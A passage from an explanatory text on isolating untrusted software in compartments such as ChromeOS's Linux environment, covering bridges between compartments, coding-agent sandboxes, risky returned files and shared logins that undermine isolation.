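Adding steps to T_B changes only the second half of each pair. A leak of the list is a state of A, so it stays unreachable whatever the tool does. This is why the developer can safely try unfamiliar programs in ChromeOS's Linux environment, as long as the isolation between the compartments holds and the developer puts nothing confidential in that environment.

A bridge adds steps that involve both compartments, so this argument no longer applies. Testing a tool on invented customers moves nothing confidential, so it causes no conflict. If the tool needs the real list, the list must enter compartment B, and the list's safety again depends on where the tool can send data, as with the plug-in that sorted the list or checked addresses on a map. If the tool also needs the whole internet, the virtual machine still protects the rest of the computer, but the original conflict returns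 inside the compartment. A coding agent's sandbox has the same limit if the agent needs both confidential files and open network access. Mohabi's sandbox inside the browser confines a hijacked script engine, but it can't protect data that a page has already received. Data-flow tracking can help here because it controls where the list may go after the tool has read it.

A file that leaves the compartment can also be dangerous. A malicious tool could return a spreadsheet that exploits a flaw in the program that opens it, so the developer would be safer accepting plain text instead.

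Online accounts can link the compartments, which is easy to overlook. If the developer logs in to the bank's code repository from the compartment for strangers' code, any program there may be able to use that login to copy or change the bank's code. Barriers between compartments on the laptop can't prevent this, because the server accepts the login as the developer's. Using a separate login that can read only one project would limit the damage to that project.
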